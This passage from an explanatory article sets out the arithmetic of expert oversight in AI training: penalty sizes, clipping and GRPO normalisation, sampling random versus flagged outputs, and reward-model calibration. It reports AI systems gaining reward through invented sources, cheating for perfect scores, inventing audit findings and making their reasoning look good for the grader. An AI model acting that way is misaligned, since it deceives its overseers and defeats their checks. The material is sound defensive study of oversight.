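| Covering up its actions | Below 0.0001% | More than 3 million |

Checking 30,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take one person 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. Anthropic used AI tools to summarise the transcripts instead.

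Checking an output after the fact comes too late to prevent failures that are too serious to allow even once. In *Learning with catastrophes* (May 2016), Christiano proposes searching for such failures in simulation. Before each real episode, a second system simulates the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. If it succeeds, the record of the attempt goes into the training data with a reward of −1, and the search starts again. Experts then spend their time judging invented situations instead of ordinary outputs. Christiano warns that the approach has serious problems and probably cannot work on its own. A powerful system's catastrophic action may also look harmless to a human judge.

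Even a determined search for catastrophic inputs may find none while some risk remains. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* therefore proposes estimating how likely the search process is to produce one, even if it never has.

### How large must the penalty be?

Checks also have to make bad behaviour unprofitable. Let every output receive an automatic score, and let some bad act, such as inventing a source, raise that score by g. An expert who checks the output notices the act and subtracts a penalty L. On average, the act changes the reward by g − p · L, so training discourages it only if:

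p · L > g

For a gain of 0.05 and checks on 1% of outputs, the penalty must exceed 5. If experts check 0.2%, it must exceed 25.

Many training programs limit the size of rewards, which also limits the penalty for dishonesty. Suppose a program clips every reward to between −1 and 1, an honest output earns 0.9, and a dishonest one earns 0.95 if unchecked and −1 if checked. If the experts check 1% of outputs, the dishonest output averages 0.99 × 0.95 − 0.01 = 0.93, so training favours it. The experts would have to check more than 2.6% of outputs to reverse this, because clipping would reduce any harsher penalty to −1.

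The normalisation in GRPO can cause a bigger problem. In a group of four honest and four dishonest answers that are otherwise identical, the dishonest ones score slightly higher if no one checks them. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns this difference, however small, into advantages of +1 for the dishonest answers and −1 for the honest ones. If an expert checks the whole group, the signs reverse, but the sizes stay the same whether the penalty is 10 or 10,000. With 1% of groups checked, a dishonest answer has an average advantage of 0.99 − 0.01 = +0.98. Experts would have to check more than half of the groups before training favoured honesty. Other differences between the answers would weaken this effect, but they would not remove the limit on how much the penalty can do.

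Developers can avoid the problem by training on the expert's grades alone. Both the gain and the penalty then appear only in checked outputs, so the observation rate p cancels out. As long as the expert grades honest outputs higher, training discourages the bad act at any p above zero, though slowly when p is low. Dividing the penalty by p has the same effect on average but adds noise. Developers can also apply the expert's findings as a separate correction, as Moya and colleagues do, so that normalising the automatic score does not shrink them.

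Imperfect grading raises the necessary penalty. If an expert recognises the bad act with probability d and wrongly accuses an honest output with probability e, the condition becomes:

p · (d − e) · L > g

With p = 1%, d = 80%, e = 5% and g = 0.05, the penalty must exceed 6.7 instead of 5. A large penalty also magnifies the effect of each false accusation. If honest answers on difficult subjects attract more false accusations, the system may learn to avoid those subjects. And if experts cannot recognise the bad act at all, no penalty will discourage it.

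### How should experts divide their time?

Suppose a system produces a million outputs a month, 100 of which contain a serious failure, and experts can grade 2,000 of the outputs. If the experts choose all 2,000 at random, they can measure an average quality of about 90% to within 1.3 percentage points. But they will find a serious failure only about once every five months.

Checking outputs that an automatic screen has flagged finds more failures than checking outputs at random. Suppose one output in 10,000 is a serious failure, and the screen flags 1% of outputs, including half of the serious failures. Then 0.5% of flagged outputs are serious failures, and 2,000 checks a month would find about ten. A weaker screen helps much less. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that its models are about twice as likely to violate its rules for model behaviour in conversations where the user's mood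 worsens. Checking only those conversations would roughly double the number of violations found per check.

Companies also decide what to check based on risk. In some of its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had people review every attempt that got a perfect score, which can be a sign of cheating. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Anthropic resumed most of them with a new automatic classifier but kept some paused until people could review them.

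The third use of expert time is to train a reward model, which can then score all million outputs. This helps training the most, because the system learns from every output instead of 0.2% of them. But the system will also learn to exploit the reward model's errors. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) argues that a reward should stay calibrated as the system changes, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the outputs it scores at 0.8 should be correct.

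Developers need random checks to find out whether this is true. If experts grade 200 random outputs that the reward model scored at about 0.8, and 120 are correct, the model is overrating such outputs by about 0.2. Chance alone would rarely cause a gap larger than 0.06. Developers cannot measure this overrating with grades the model has already trained on, because it may fit them too well, or with grades of flagged outputs, which are unusually bad. They should therefore use each random grade to test the current reward model before adding it to the training data.

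Random checks of unflagged outputs show what the screen misses, but 500 checks that find no failures can only establish that fewer than about 0.6% of unflagged outputs are failures. A million unflagged outputs could still contain nearly 6,000 failures. Random checks can therefore measure common faults well. To estimate how many rare failures a screen misses, developers need other tests, such as planting known failures and counting how many the screen catches.

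A reasonable division would be 500 random checks and 1,500 checks of flagged outputs. Compared with making all 2,000 checks random, this doubles the error in the estimate of average quality to 2.6 points, but the experts find about seven or eight serious failures a month instead of 0.2. With no random checks, they would find ten but could not measure average quality or test the reward model fairly. More random checks make sense when the system has just changed, because the reward model and the screen may then have new errors.

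The share of outputs checked at random also determines the incentive for any bad act that the screen misses. With 500 random checks per million outputs, the chance of a check, p, is 0.05%, so a penalty added to an automatic score must exceed 2,000 times the gain from the act to deter it. At such low rates, random checks are useful mainly for measurement, and a good reward model or a better screen has to provide the rewards that discourage bad acts.

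If the screen is an AI system, its training needs to include ordinary cases as well as suspicious ones. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to audit other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they rewarded it for each concerning finding or correct detection, it learnt to invent alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established. Rewarding the better of two investigations worked better, but they also had to include models with nothing to find. When these models made up half of the training, the auditor scored 99.6 out of 100 for avoiding false alarms and slightly exceeded a much larger model in audit quality.

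Some of the random checks should examine the grading process as well as the outputs. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, an error exposed Claude Mythos Preview's private reasoning to the process that set its rewards in about 8% of training episodes. This can teach a model to make its reasoning look good, which makes the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. If someone had inspected 36 random episodes, including everything the reward process received, they would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one affected episode.
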